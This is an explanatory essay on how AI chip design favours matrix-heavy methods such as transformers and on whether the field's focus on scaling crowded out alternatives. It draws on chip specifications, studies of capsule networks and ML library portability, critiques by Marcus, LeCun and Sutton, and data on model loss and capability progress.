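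Each layer of a neural network computes its weighted sums for a batch of examples by multiplying two large grids of numbers, called matrices. This suits chips because each number is used in many calculations. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes about 2 billion operations but involves only 3 million numbers, including the result, so the chip does more than 600 operations for every number it moves. Adding the same matrices takes only 1 million operations, or one for every three numbers moved.

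Chips calculate much faster than they fetch data. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, rates its 2026 chip, Rubin, at 130 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, and the chip's memory at 22 trillion bytes a second. A 32-bit number takes up four bytes, so the memory can move 5.5 trillion numbers a second. Each addition reads two numbers and writes one, so the memory can support about 1.8 trillion additions a second. A program that only added long lists of numbers would use less than 2% of the chip's capacity for ordinary 32-bit operations.

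NVIDIA's chips also contain special circuits, called tensor cores, that do nothing except multiply small matrices. A method that cannot use them has to make do with the slower general circuits. If the matrix circuits are R times faster, and the method needs s times fewer operations than its rival, then

relative time = R / s

Suppose R is 15 and a new method needs one-fifth as many operations as a neural network of similar accuracy. The new method still takes 15 / 5 = 3 times as long. A researcher who compared their running times would conclude that the new method was slow, even though it does much less computation.

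A ratio of 15 was about right for the chips of the early 2020s, but the ratio has since doubled. The table gives peak speeds, in trillions of operations a second, for 16-bit matrix multiplication and for ordinary 32-bit operations. The figures for the A100 and H100 come from the reseller Exxact's *Comparing NVIDIA Tensor Core GPUs*, and those for the B200 and Rubin come from NVIDIA. All exclude the higher speeds NVIDIA quotes for matrices in which half the values are zero.

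| Chip | Matrix | Ordinary | Ratio | Relative time with a fifth of the operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 19.5 | 16 | 3.2 |
| H100 | 989 | 67 | 15 | 3.0 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 75 | 30 | 6.0 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 130 | 31 | 6.2 |

These are peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach. The comparison is also between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, because NVIDIA's sheet lists no 16-bit speed for ordinary operations. The ratio would probably be lower if both speeds were for the same precision.

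The speed advantage of Rubin's matrix circuits depends as much on numerical precision as on matrix multiplication. With 8-bit numbers, they are about 135 times faster than the chip's ordinary 32-bit circuits, and with 4-bit numbers about 270 times faster. At full 32-bit precision, the advantage falls to about three times. Neural networks tolerate low-precision arithmetic well, so they get the large speedups. A method that needed high precision would benefit little from the matrix circuits, even if it consisted entirely of matrix multiplication.

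A method can also suffer badly if only a small part of it fails to fit. Let f be the share of its operations that cannot use the matrix circuits. Compared with a method that has the same number of operations and can use those circuits for all of them,

relative time = (1 − f) + f × R

With R at 31, a method in which 10% of the operations don't fit takes 0.9 + 3.1 = 4 times as long as one in which they all fit. At 1%, it takes 1.3 times as long. The chip can reduce the slowdown by doing both kinds of work at once, but one unusual step added to an ordinary network may still take up most of the running time.

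The handicap appears on real chips, even between two kinds of neural network. Lavin (2024) found that EfficientNet, a family of image-recognition networks designed to use few operations, reached only 5% to 8% of a graphics chip's peak speed. Lavin's own design, ConvFirst, reached 47% to 55%. At those rates, EfficientNet would need to use about one-eighth as many operations as ConvFirst to finish in the same time. Some of the gap is due to software, because Lavin wrote special code for ConvFirst. EfficientNet still became popular, so a design can succeed despite fitting the chips poorly.

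### Capsule networks

The capsule network, which Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2017, is the best-known recent idea that may have lost the hardware lottery. Ordinary convolutional networks are poor at recognising rotated objects and at representing how parts make up a whole. A capsule is a group of units that together describe one part, including its position. In a step called routing by agreement, each capsule sends its output mainly to the higher-level capsules whose estimates match it. For example, the capsules for an eye and a mouth in the right positions would both send their output mainly to the same face capsule.

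In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) reported that the operations in capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but poorly on graphics chips and on Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which are chips made for neural networks. Almost all machine learning research used graphics chips or TPUs.

Much of the trouble came from software. AI programs do most of their work by calling kernels, short pieces of code that experts have tuned by hand for one operation on one type of chip. Experts had written excellent kernels for standard operations but none for capsules. Programs that generated kernels automatically were unreliable. In one of Barham and Isard's tests, on an ordinary convolution, the generated code was still eight times slower than hand-tuned code after an hour's search. In another, the tool Tensor Comprehensions took about 17 minutes to find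 code that beat a hand-tuned version. The fastest way to run a capsule network was to assemble it from standard operations, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

Others soon reduced the handicap. In *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, Nair and Jiang (2018) used the same tool to write new kernels and trained a capsule network 2.2 times faster. They did this at Princeton, apparently for a course, so at least some of the work was within students' reach. A few people can fix bad software in months, which makes it a much smaller obstacle than the wrong chip.

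Hooker says that the point stands whether or not capsule networks are the future of computer vision, and they don't seem to have been. Air Street Press' *Who remembers capsule networks*, from an investor's newsletter, recalls that when the transformer appeared in 2017, one reader asked what it could do for capsule networks. The transformer came to dominate the field, while capsule networks fell out of fashion. Slow code may have contributed, but capsule networks also may not have worked well enough on difficult images.

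Later chips make the hardware explanation less convincing. Even without its matrix circuits, Rubin does nearly seven times as many ordinary operations a second as the A100 did in 2020. Anyone can now cheaply train a capsule network of the size used in 2017, even with slow kernels. If the idea had been clearly better and only too expensive, somebody would probably have revived it. But small tests might not show an idea's value if, like deep learning, it only became impressive at a much larger scale.

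### Moving software between chips

In *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Mince, Dinh and colleagues, including Hooker, measured how much researchers lose when they move software from one kind of chip to another. They picked between 63 and 65 functions from each of the three main machine learning libraries, PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, including the most-used functions and a random selection of more and less common ones. They then ran each library's own tests for those functions on a graphics chip and on a TPU.

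| Library and chip | All tests passed | Some tests failed | All tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, graphics chip | 92% | 3% | 5% |
| PyTorch, TPU | 57% | 27% | 17% |
| TensorFlow, graphics chip | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| TensorFlow, TPU | 71% | 15% | 14% |
| JAX, graphics chip | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| JAX, TPU | 97% | 0% | 3% |

The worst result was for PyTorch on the TPU, where 44% of functions failed at least one test. Mince and colleagues describe this as losing more than 40% of key functions, which is too strong, because only 17% failed completely and 8% also had at least one failure on the graphics chip. More surprisingly, popular functions did no better than obscure ones. Among the 20 most-used PyTorch functions, 46% failed at least one test on the TPU.

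The functions that did run were often very slow. Of the 43 PyTorch functions that Mince and colleagues could time on both chips, 35 (81.4%) took more than ten times as long on the TPU. A sorting function slowed down the most, from 0.16 milliseconds to 948, or about 6,000 times as long. The function for a standard image convolution, one of the main operations in deep learning, took only about 1.5 times as long. Moving to the TPU would therefore have severely slowed an unusual method based on sorting, but might hardly have affected an ordinary image network. The pattern has exceptions, such as the Adamax optimiser, a standard tool for training neural networks, which slowed down almost as much as sorting.

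JAX gave the opposite result, with about 92% of its functions running faster on the TPU than on the graphics chip. Google built JAX with the TPU in mind, whereas PyTorch's developers added TPU support later through a separate library. The three samples contain different functions, so the comparison is inexact, but JAX's results suggest that the TPU could handle a wide range of work and that PyTorch's poor results on it came from the software.

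The slowdowns are probably larger than a research project would experience. The tests were short, while training a model can take weeks, so a one-time delay at the start would hardly matter. The software versions also date from 2022 and 2023, and a researcher with access to both chips could have used PyTorch on the graphics chip. The study is good evidence that moving away from the usual combination of chip and library hurt performance substantially, but it did not test whether the ideas that suffered from the move were any good.

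### Chips designed around transformers

Chip designers limit new ideas, but they also adapt chips to successful ones. In *Exciting Directions for ML Models and the Implications for Computing Hardware*, a 2023 keynote at Hot Chips, the industry's main technical conference, Google engineers described how AI models were developing and what that meant for chip design. They said, for instance, that models that use only part of their network for each input need more memory and faster connections. Deep learning first succeeded on chips that no one had designed for it, and later chips were designed for it partly because of that success.

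On the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, Google DeepMind researchers Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg describe the result as a feedback loop. Chips favour certain algorithms, those algorithms dominate, and companies then build even more specialised chips for them. Other types of machine lack support because nobody uses them, and the lack of support keeps people from adopting them. This is the same process as the increasing returns that Arthur described, but it is harder to break because a new chip costs far more than a new program. In 2020, Hooker put the cost of developing a chip at $30 million to $80 million and the time at two to three years.

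NVIDIA's recent chips show how far the specialisation has gone. The B300, which reached customers in 2025, does the transformer's attention calculations twice as fast as the B200. But it is much slower at calculations with 64-bit numbers, the precision that many scientific simulations need. A board of eight B300 chips can do 10 trillion of these operations a second, compared with 296 trillion for eight B200s. NVIDIA's Rubin chip restores most of that speed, but scientists cannot count on each new chip being better for them than the last.

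Deep learning researchers can also lose out when chips change. Rounding a neural network's weights to 8-bit whole numbers is a common way to make it cheaper to run. Eight B200 chips can do about 36 quadrillion operations a second on such numbers, but eight of the newer Rubin chips can do only 2 quadrillion, because NVIDIA has put its effort into other low-precision formats. Anyone whose compression method depends on whole numbers now has to change it or stay with older chips.

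Rubin also has circuits that skip values close to zero. NVIDIA said at Hot Chips in 2026 that they work throughout the transformer, both in attention and in the ordinary layers between, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). This partly confirms Hooker's prediction. She wrote in 2020 that chips could not yet benefit from pruning, a technique that removes unimportant weights wherever they occur, but probably would within a few generations. NVIDIA's circuits do exploit zeros, but they require two in every group of four values, so researchers who want the extra speed have to adapt pruning to that pattern.

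Some chips are even more specialised. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip meant to run only transformers. NVIDIA now sells racks of Groq 3 chips just for the stage in which a language model writes its answer piece by piece, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. NVIDIA claims that using these racks alongside Rubin will produce up to 35 times as much output for the same electricity. If chips like these replace general ones in data centres, a rival to the transformer will have fewer machines to run on.

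There are also chips for other kinds of computation. The British company Graphcore built a processor with 1,216 independent cores, which can run 7,296 separate instructions at once. Graphcore's *Delving deep into modern computer vision models* claims that the processor beats graphics chips on networks whose operations don't combine into large matrix multiplications. Graphcore is judging its own product, though the reasoning is sound. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg mention Stella Nera, a design that replaces multiplication with looking up stored results and adding them. Hooker lists chips that compute with light, analogue signals or imitations of nerve cells. She expected them all to struggle for funding because none had an immediate commercial use.

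### State space models

Mamba is the best-known state space model, an alternative to the transformer that carries forward a compact summary of a text. Its first version, from 2023, updated the summary with a calculation that could not use the chip's matrix multiplication circuits. For Mamba-2, in 2024, its designers Tri Dao and Albert Gu accepted a more restricted update so that they could rewrite most of the calculation as matrix multiplication. This made the core of the model several times faster.

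Mamba's history fits the weak claim well because the chip influenced which version of the idea people developed but did not stop them from pursuing it. Nobody knows whether the original, less restricted update would have led to better models if chips had run it just as quickly.

State space models also show that a method whose savings grow with the size of the problem will eventually overcome a fixed hardware disadvantage. The number of operations in attention grows with the square of the text's length, because the model compares every word with every other. In a state space model, it grows only in proportion to the length. Suppose the two need the same number of operations for a text of 1,000 words. At 10,000 words, the state space model needs ten times fewer. If it cannot use the matrix circuits and R is 31, it still takes about three times as long. But at 31,000 words the two are equally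 fast, and at 310,000 the state space model is ten times faster. Much of a real transformer's computation is outside attention, so the state space model would catch up only at a greater length.

ServeTheHome reported that inputs to language models are growing from between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to between 100,000 and 400,000, as models work through long tasks with many steps. NVIDIA responded by improving the transformer. Rubin can keep only the most relevant tokens when it calculates attention, which makes the later steps about twice as fast. It is sensible to sell this to customers who already use transformers, and it also delays the point when switching to another design becomes worthwhile.

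### Did a better idea lose?

Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Bad ideas and ideas that nobody develops because they run slowly both leave behind a few disappointing results.

Researchers can partly separate a method's merit from its fit to the chip by counting operations instead of hours. If a method reaches the same accuracy as a rival with fewer operations but takes longer to run, the chip explains the delay. This comparison works for small, finished systems such as EfficientNet, but not for an idea whose value would appear only after years of improvement or at a much larger scale, because someone would first have to pay to run it.

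*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that the hardware lottery may now favour transformers over text diffusion, in which a model starts from noise and refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. But if text diffusion loses, the chips are probably not the reason, because text diffusion models usually contain a transformer, consist mostly of matrix multiplication, and can work on many words at the same time, which suits graphics chips well.

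The recurrent neural network, which dominated language processing before 2017, is a better candidate for an idea that lost because it fit the chips poorly. It reads a text one word at a time, which leaves much of a graphics chip idle during training. The transformer can process all the words together, which is partly why it replaced the recurrent network. But the transformer also gave better translations and made it easier to link words that are far apart, and nobody can say how much each advantage contributed to its success.

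Graphics chips are also much less restrictive than the term "lottery" suggests. They run weather models, physics simulations and many other programs. Deep learning benefited from this flexibility, since NVIDIA had made its chips programmable enough for scientists before AlexNet's makers used them. A very good idea may also succeed on the slower circuits. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg give the example of k-d trees, a way of organising data that makes it quicker to find similar items. By their estimate, k-d trees sped up such searches roughly 30,000 times, about as much as forty years of better chips. An improvement that large would far outweigh running on circuits 31 times slower.

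The hardware lottery therefore matters most for ideas that are two, five or ten times better in principle, and for ideas that are worse at first and need long development. Most promising ideas are probably of these kinds. Neural networks were for decades, so they are the best evidence for the strong claim, although they lost only temporarily. There is no comparable evidence that a better method than deep learning is losing today. The weak claim has much better evidence, including measured speeds, functions that failed, and the experience of people who tried to run something unusual.

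### Making unusual ideas cheaper to try

If the main problem is that neglected ideas are hard to try, researchers can make them easier to try without knowing which is best. Hooker recommends better software first, such as programming languages that let researchers describe a calculation without specifying how a particular chip should do it, and tools that tune the code automatically. Davies (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Conventional Hardware Architectures for Deep-Learning*, similarly argues that chip designers should treat mature software as a basic requirement of any new design. The experience with capsule networks and PyTorch suggests that a small amount of money would do the most good if spent on software.

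New chips are harder to pay for. Engineers can rewire some chips after manufacture, which avoids the cost of making a new one for each idea, but programming them is slow and difficult. A company that designs a conventional chip needs a use for it that will last at least three years, so it normally chooses an operation that people already rely on. Governments have spent large sums on chip research, including $1.5 billion that DARPA committed in 2018. Hooker thinks even that may be far too little, because chips made from new materials can take 10 to 20 years to develop.

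Researchers can also influence which chips companies build. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises them to write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before that hardware is widely available, so that manufacturers can see a market. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg would rather make existing chips more general. Today's models would then run somewhat slower, which the companies buying the chips have little reason to accept. Graphics chips became general enough for neural networks because NVIDIA took a risk by making them programmable before AI researchers were important customers.

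## Has scaling crowded out better approaches?

Several of the best-known critics of scaling are deep learning researchers themselves. Yann LeCun pioneered convolutional networks, Ilya Sutskever helped to build AlexNet, and François Chollet wrote Keras, a popular software library for neural networks. They and critics from other traditions have claimed that scaling would stall, that other methods would have done better, and that other methods never got the people and money they needed. People often conflate these claims. Progress up to December 2026 is strong evidence against the first, but much weaker evidence on the other two, because a method can keep improving while a better one goes undeveloped.

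### The Bitter Lesson

The usual defence of scaling comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton described a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying to do. Then the program stops improving, and a more general method that can use more computing power overtakes it. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game.

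The argument depends on whether a program with built-in knowledge can make use of more computing power. Suppose such knowledge makes a program five times as efficient as a general method, and the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years. If the knowledge-based program cannot use the extra power, the general method catches up in under five years, but if it can, it stays five times as efficient indefinitely. Sutton believed that built-in knowledge usually hinders the use of extra power, because it makes programs complicated and hard to enlarge.

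The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within days. His *A Better Lesson* (2019) argued that human ingenuity had merely moved to another part of the system. Convolutional networks, for example, do well on images partly because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears. Sutton's essay recommends search and learning in general, and does not mention language models. It is a good argument against hand-written rules, but a weak one for putting most of a field's effort into a single kind of learning.

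Defenders of the field's concentration on deep learning also argue that researchers go where the results are. Few people complain that doctors neglect alternatives to the germ theory of disease. The comparison works only if the leading approach is also where an additional researcher would contribute most. A field might reasonably have most of its researchers work on deep learning and still gain more from one additional person working on something else.

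### What language models might lack

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that researchers would have to supplement deep learning with other techniques to reach general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. He listed ten weaknesses of deep learning, including its need for large amounts of data and its difficulty distinguishing causation from correlation. He proposed combining neural networks with the explicit rules and variables of symbolic AI, rather than abandoning them. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he added that the scaling laws were only observed regularities that might stop holding, and that a model could get better at predicting the next word without gaining understanding.

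By 2025 Marcus was claiming some vindication. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) points out that language models did better on many problems when they could write and run code, and the program that runs the code is a symbolic system. Lean, a symbolic program that checks every step of a proof by formal rules, gives him another example from recent mathematics. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the mathematics papers that OpenAI posted in October 2026 came with code that a computer can check.

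Marcus is right that the most successful systems are not purely neural. But in these systems a neural network writes the code or finds the proof, and a symbolic program runs the code or checks the proof. Marcus expected that researchers would need to build symbols into the reasoning itself, but they made a lot of progress by giving a large network access to ordinary software.

LeCun's objection is that language models have no adequate model of the physical world. In talks since 2024 he has supported this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second:

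16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 10^14 bytes

That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. The calculation treats every byte as equally informative, although what a person sees barely changes from one moment to the next. LeCun replies that a learner needs this redundancy to discover how the world works. People blind from birth grow up intelligent, so vision cannot be essential, but they still learn by moving and touching.

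In 2023 LeCun also gave a mathematical reason for thinking that models that write one token at a time were doomed. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, then for an answer n tokens long

probability that the answer is correct = (1 − e)^n

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens about 0.005%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. But models trained to reason can recover from errors, because they check intermediate steps and go back when something looks wrong. They now write tens of thousands of tokens on a hard problem and still reach the right answer.

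LeCun has not softened his conclusion. He left Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he called large language models a dead end at a conference in July 2026. *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (IT之家, 2026) reports that in Seoul that October he acknowledged that they excel at programming and mathematics, which he attributed to the predictable sequences in those subjects. He said that most of what happens in the world is harder to predict, and that there are still no robots that can do a task without training and no cars that can drive themselves anywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in hours. In November he repeated that systems trained only on written data would never reach human-level intelligence (IT之家, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*, 2026).

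This concession makes his position easier to defend, but it leaves him claiming much less. Before AI began to solve famous open problems in mathematics, few mathematicians would have called the solution to one a predictable sequence. Developers now train the leading models on images and the results of the models' own actions as well as text, so his claim about text could be true without ruling out today's approach.

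The evidence is better for LeCun's view that perception is a weakness. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average for the five fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. These results are consistent with models having learned a great deal from language but less from visual data. They don't show that LeCun's alternative would perceive better, and a score of 96% is hard to reconcile with having no internal representation of the world at all.

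In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, argued that copying human data could not take AI much beyond what people already know. They wanted systems that learn mainly from what happens when they act, with rewards that come from the world, such as an exam result or a change in someone's heart rate, rather than from a person's opinion of the answer. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that September, Sutton said that language models imitate people and have no goals of their own in the world, so they cannot be surprised by what happens and learn from it. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, as another instance of the bitter lesson.

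AI companies have since moved some way towards Sutton's position. A model that tries thousands of solutions to a programming problem and gets a reward when the program runs is learning from experience. A proof checker gives mathematicians' models the same kind of objective reward. But most models stop learning after training. Sutton wants them to keep learning while they are in use, and he doubts that imitating text is the right way to start.

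### Money, attention and ideas

Other critics worry less about what deep learning lacks than about what scaling displaces. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned that large language models were taking researchers' time away from approaches that need less data and would also serve people whose languages have little written text. In the paper's view, the models could pass tests of language understanding by manipulating the form of language, without any grasp of meaning. The paper recommended research directions beyond ever larger models. Bender remains unpersuaded by the technology's progress, and she and Alex Hanna attacked the claims made for it in *The AI Con* (2025).

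Resources devoted to large models are unavailable for other approaches however well the models do, so their success cannot completely refute this argument. It does weaken the paper's premise that models succeed on language tests only by imitating form. If that were true, it would be surprising for the same kind of model to settle open problems whose solutions nobody had written down.

In a June 2024 interview with Patel, Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards general intelligence by perhaps five to ten years. He argued that OpenAI's example had prompted the leading laboratories to stop publishing their research, and that excitement over language models had drawn money and attention away from everything else. The estimate was a guess, and he didn't say how he had reached it.

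Sutskever made a similar complaint to Patel in November 2025, a year and a half after leaving OpenAI. He divided recent history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. He said scaling had given companies a low-risk way to spend money, since they knew roughly what a larger model would achieve. As a result, everyone did the same thing, and there were now more companies than ideas. He expected a return to research with much bigger computers.

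### The AAAI survey

Doubts about scaling were common among AI researchers in early 2025. AAAI, a professional society for AI researchers, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. In the section on general intelligence, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce it (AAAI, 2025).

The survey question covered all current approaches, but the press often reports the result as a verdict on one technology. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, for example, says that 76% of the 475 researchers doubted that scaling large language models would be enough. A respondent who thought language models would need a new kind of memory and one who thought all of deep learning was a mistake could both have answered "unlikely" to the survey question.

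The survey had 475 participants in total, but they chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. If the questions on general intelligence drew similar shares, the 76% represents between 110 and 200 people. Researchers with strong opinions on the subject may have been more likely to answer.

Of the respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, about 20% were students, and 53% were in North America. Probably few worked at the companies building the largest models, where people knew more about unpublished results but also had more reason to be enthusiastic. Many respondents may also have had other priorities. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 77% put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing general intelligence directly.

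The respondents' views on symbolic AI were closer to Marcus's than to the companies'. AAAI asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques a system would need to reason at a human level. Some 62% said at least half, and 25% said three-quarters or more. Those answers look too high now, unless every use of a code interpreter or proof checker counts as a symbolic technique. The survey took place when the first reasoning models were still new, and respondents had little evidence to draw on.

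One of the 17 chapters in AAAI's report covers the diversity of research approaches. The chapter on reasoning says that methods with guaranteed correctness are "considerably less in vogue" than generative AI, even though engineers depend on them to verify chips and software. Only 37% of respondents to the questions on reasoning thought that a process had to guarantee correct results to count as reasoning. In response, the chapter suggests that the field better explain the success of formal methods.

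### Forecasts of a wall

Several critics made checkable forecasts that improvement would slow or stop. In March 2022, Marcus wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall. In December 2024, Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet and companies had used most of its text.

The most direct evidence on pretraining is the loss that OpenAI published for its own models in November 2026. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. At each position in a text, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then takes the negative natural logarithm and averages the results. Going backwards from the loss gives the model's typical probability for the correct token:

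typical probability = e^(−loss)

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. These gains are modest compared with the change in what the models could do, which is one reason critics and enthusiasts could disagree about the same curve in 2024.

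Progress in pretraining did pause. GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4, but its loss of 0.904 was hardly any better. Anthropic measures loss on different data, and its figure was 0.279 for three successive Claude Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's figures. People who said in late 2024 that pretraining had slowed were right about the released models but wrong to infer that it could not improve much further. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the earlier rate, going from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would have taken six and a half years instead of two and a half.

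Results on hard problems support the same conclusion. In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems with unpublished answers, and the best models solved less than 2% of them. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that models reached 94% by September 2026. He had predicted 32% by the end of that year, though he was more optimistic than most forecasters. In November, AI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in optimisation, called one of the two big open problems in the subject.

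Todd scored forecasts made over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. So the critics were not alone in expecting too little progress. But critics who claim to have found a basic defect in the method should be better than the average forecaster at predicting where it will fail, and in mathematics and programming they were worse.

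*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay from 2026, argues that nobody can measure whether AI progress is speeding up or hitting a wall. Test scores can rank models, but a ten-point gain at one level may represent a much larger or smaller advance than a ten-point gain at another. This is a good reason to distrust a graph that shows capability curving up or down. It is a weaker objection to the claim that AI has not hit a wall, because a model that proves a theorem has done something earlier models could not, even if the size of the advance can't be measured.

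The forecasts about physical skill have held up better. No one has built the robots LeCun described, which would need no training, and no one sells a car that can drive itself everywhere. Progress in mathematics does not test his prediction that there is a limit to what language can teach.

### Bigger models or better algorithms

If AI kept improving because companies made models bigger, the critics were wrong about scaling. They have a partial defence if it kept improving because researchers found better methods, since progress would then have needed new ideas. Jared Kaplan, who helped discover the scaling laws, published evidence for the second explanation in December 2026.

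Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. Outsiders had usually guessed higher. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), thinks that Anthropic's largest models were probably exceptions.

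Epoch AI had already estimated the effect from public data. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developers need about six times less computing power each year to reach the same capability. One can combine this with the growth in computing power itself. If a company's training runs grow by a factor of c each year, then

share of progress due to algorithms = ln 6 / (ln 6 + ln c)

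Algorithms account for 56% of the combined gain if training runs grow fourfold a year, 72% if they double each year, and all of it if they stay the same size. Kaplan's statement is therefore what one would expect if Anthropic had not been enlarging its training runs very fast.

Reinforcement learning was the most important new ingredient. The table gives each model's pretraining loss and its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Loss is comparable only between models from the same company. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so the scores are not strictly comparable between companies either.

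| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same prediction loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was better at prediction than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Chollet's ARC benchmark shows a similar jump from GPT-4o to o3. He designed it in 2019 because he thought ordinary benchmarks rewarded memory, and its visual puzzles require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. GPT-4o solved about 5% of them. In December 2024 an early version of o3 solved 76%, though OpenAI had trained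 it partly on the test's public examples.

Chollet called that result a real advance and said that earlier models could not have reached it by growing larger. Both sides of the debate can cite it as evidence. Scaling pretraining did not solve ARC, as he had predicted, but the solution came from a company that he had accused less than six months earlier of holding the field back.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning arrived. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist noted in November 2026 that this speed-up was mostly at OpenAI, and that progress at Anthropic sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Each company may have had one jump, at different times, from the same technique. If so, a few large ideas produced the speed-up,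 and it will last only if researchers find more of them.

It does not follow that computing power has stopped mattering. Kaplan thinks that a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a training run, but he also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Researchers use it to test ideas, generate training data and run reinforcement learning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

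software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In Tadepalli's model, doubling the number of researchers alone raises progress by 46%, doubling their computers alone raises it by 37%, and doubling both doubles it. Tadepalli took the exponents from another analyst, and they are rough, but it is reasonable to assume that neither researchers nor computers produce much progress without the other.

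Some ideas also work well only at a large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient in one of 10^25. A university laboratory testing it on the smaller run would see a 10% gain and might not publish. A company testing it on the larger run would need only a quarter of the compute. "Algorithmic progress" may therefore depend heavily on scale, a dependence that Kaplan's statement about the size of training runs does not capture.

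Most of this progress also took place inside deep learning. Raschka calls much of the work on pretraining boring, and gives the example of deciding how much code to include in the training data. The revival of reinforcement learning is a better example of variety, because reinforcement learning is older than deep learning and has its own tradition. A defender can fairly say that the field is not stuck, since the paradigm has absorbed reinforcement learning, search, tools and proof checkers. Critics can reply that researchers outside the mainstream developed several of these ideas.

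### Would another method have done better?

A fair comparison would give two approaches the same money, people and computing power for ten years, and nobody has run one. Only narrower comparisons exist, and other approaches win some of them.

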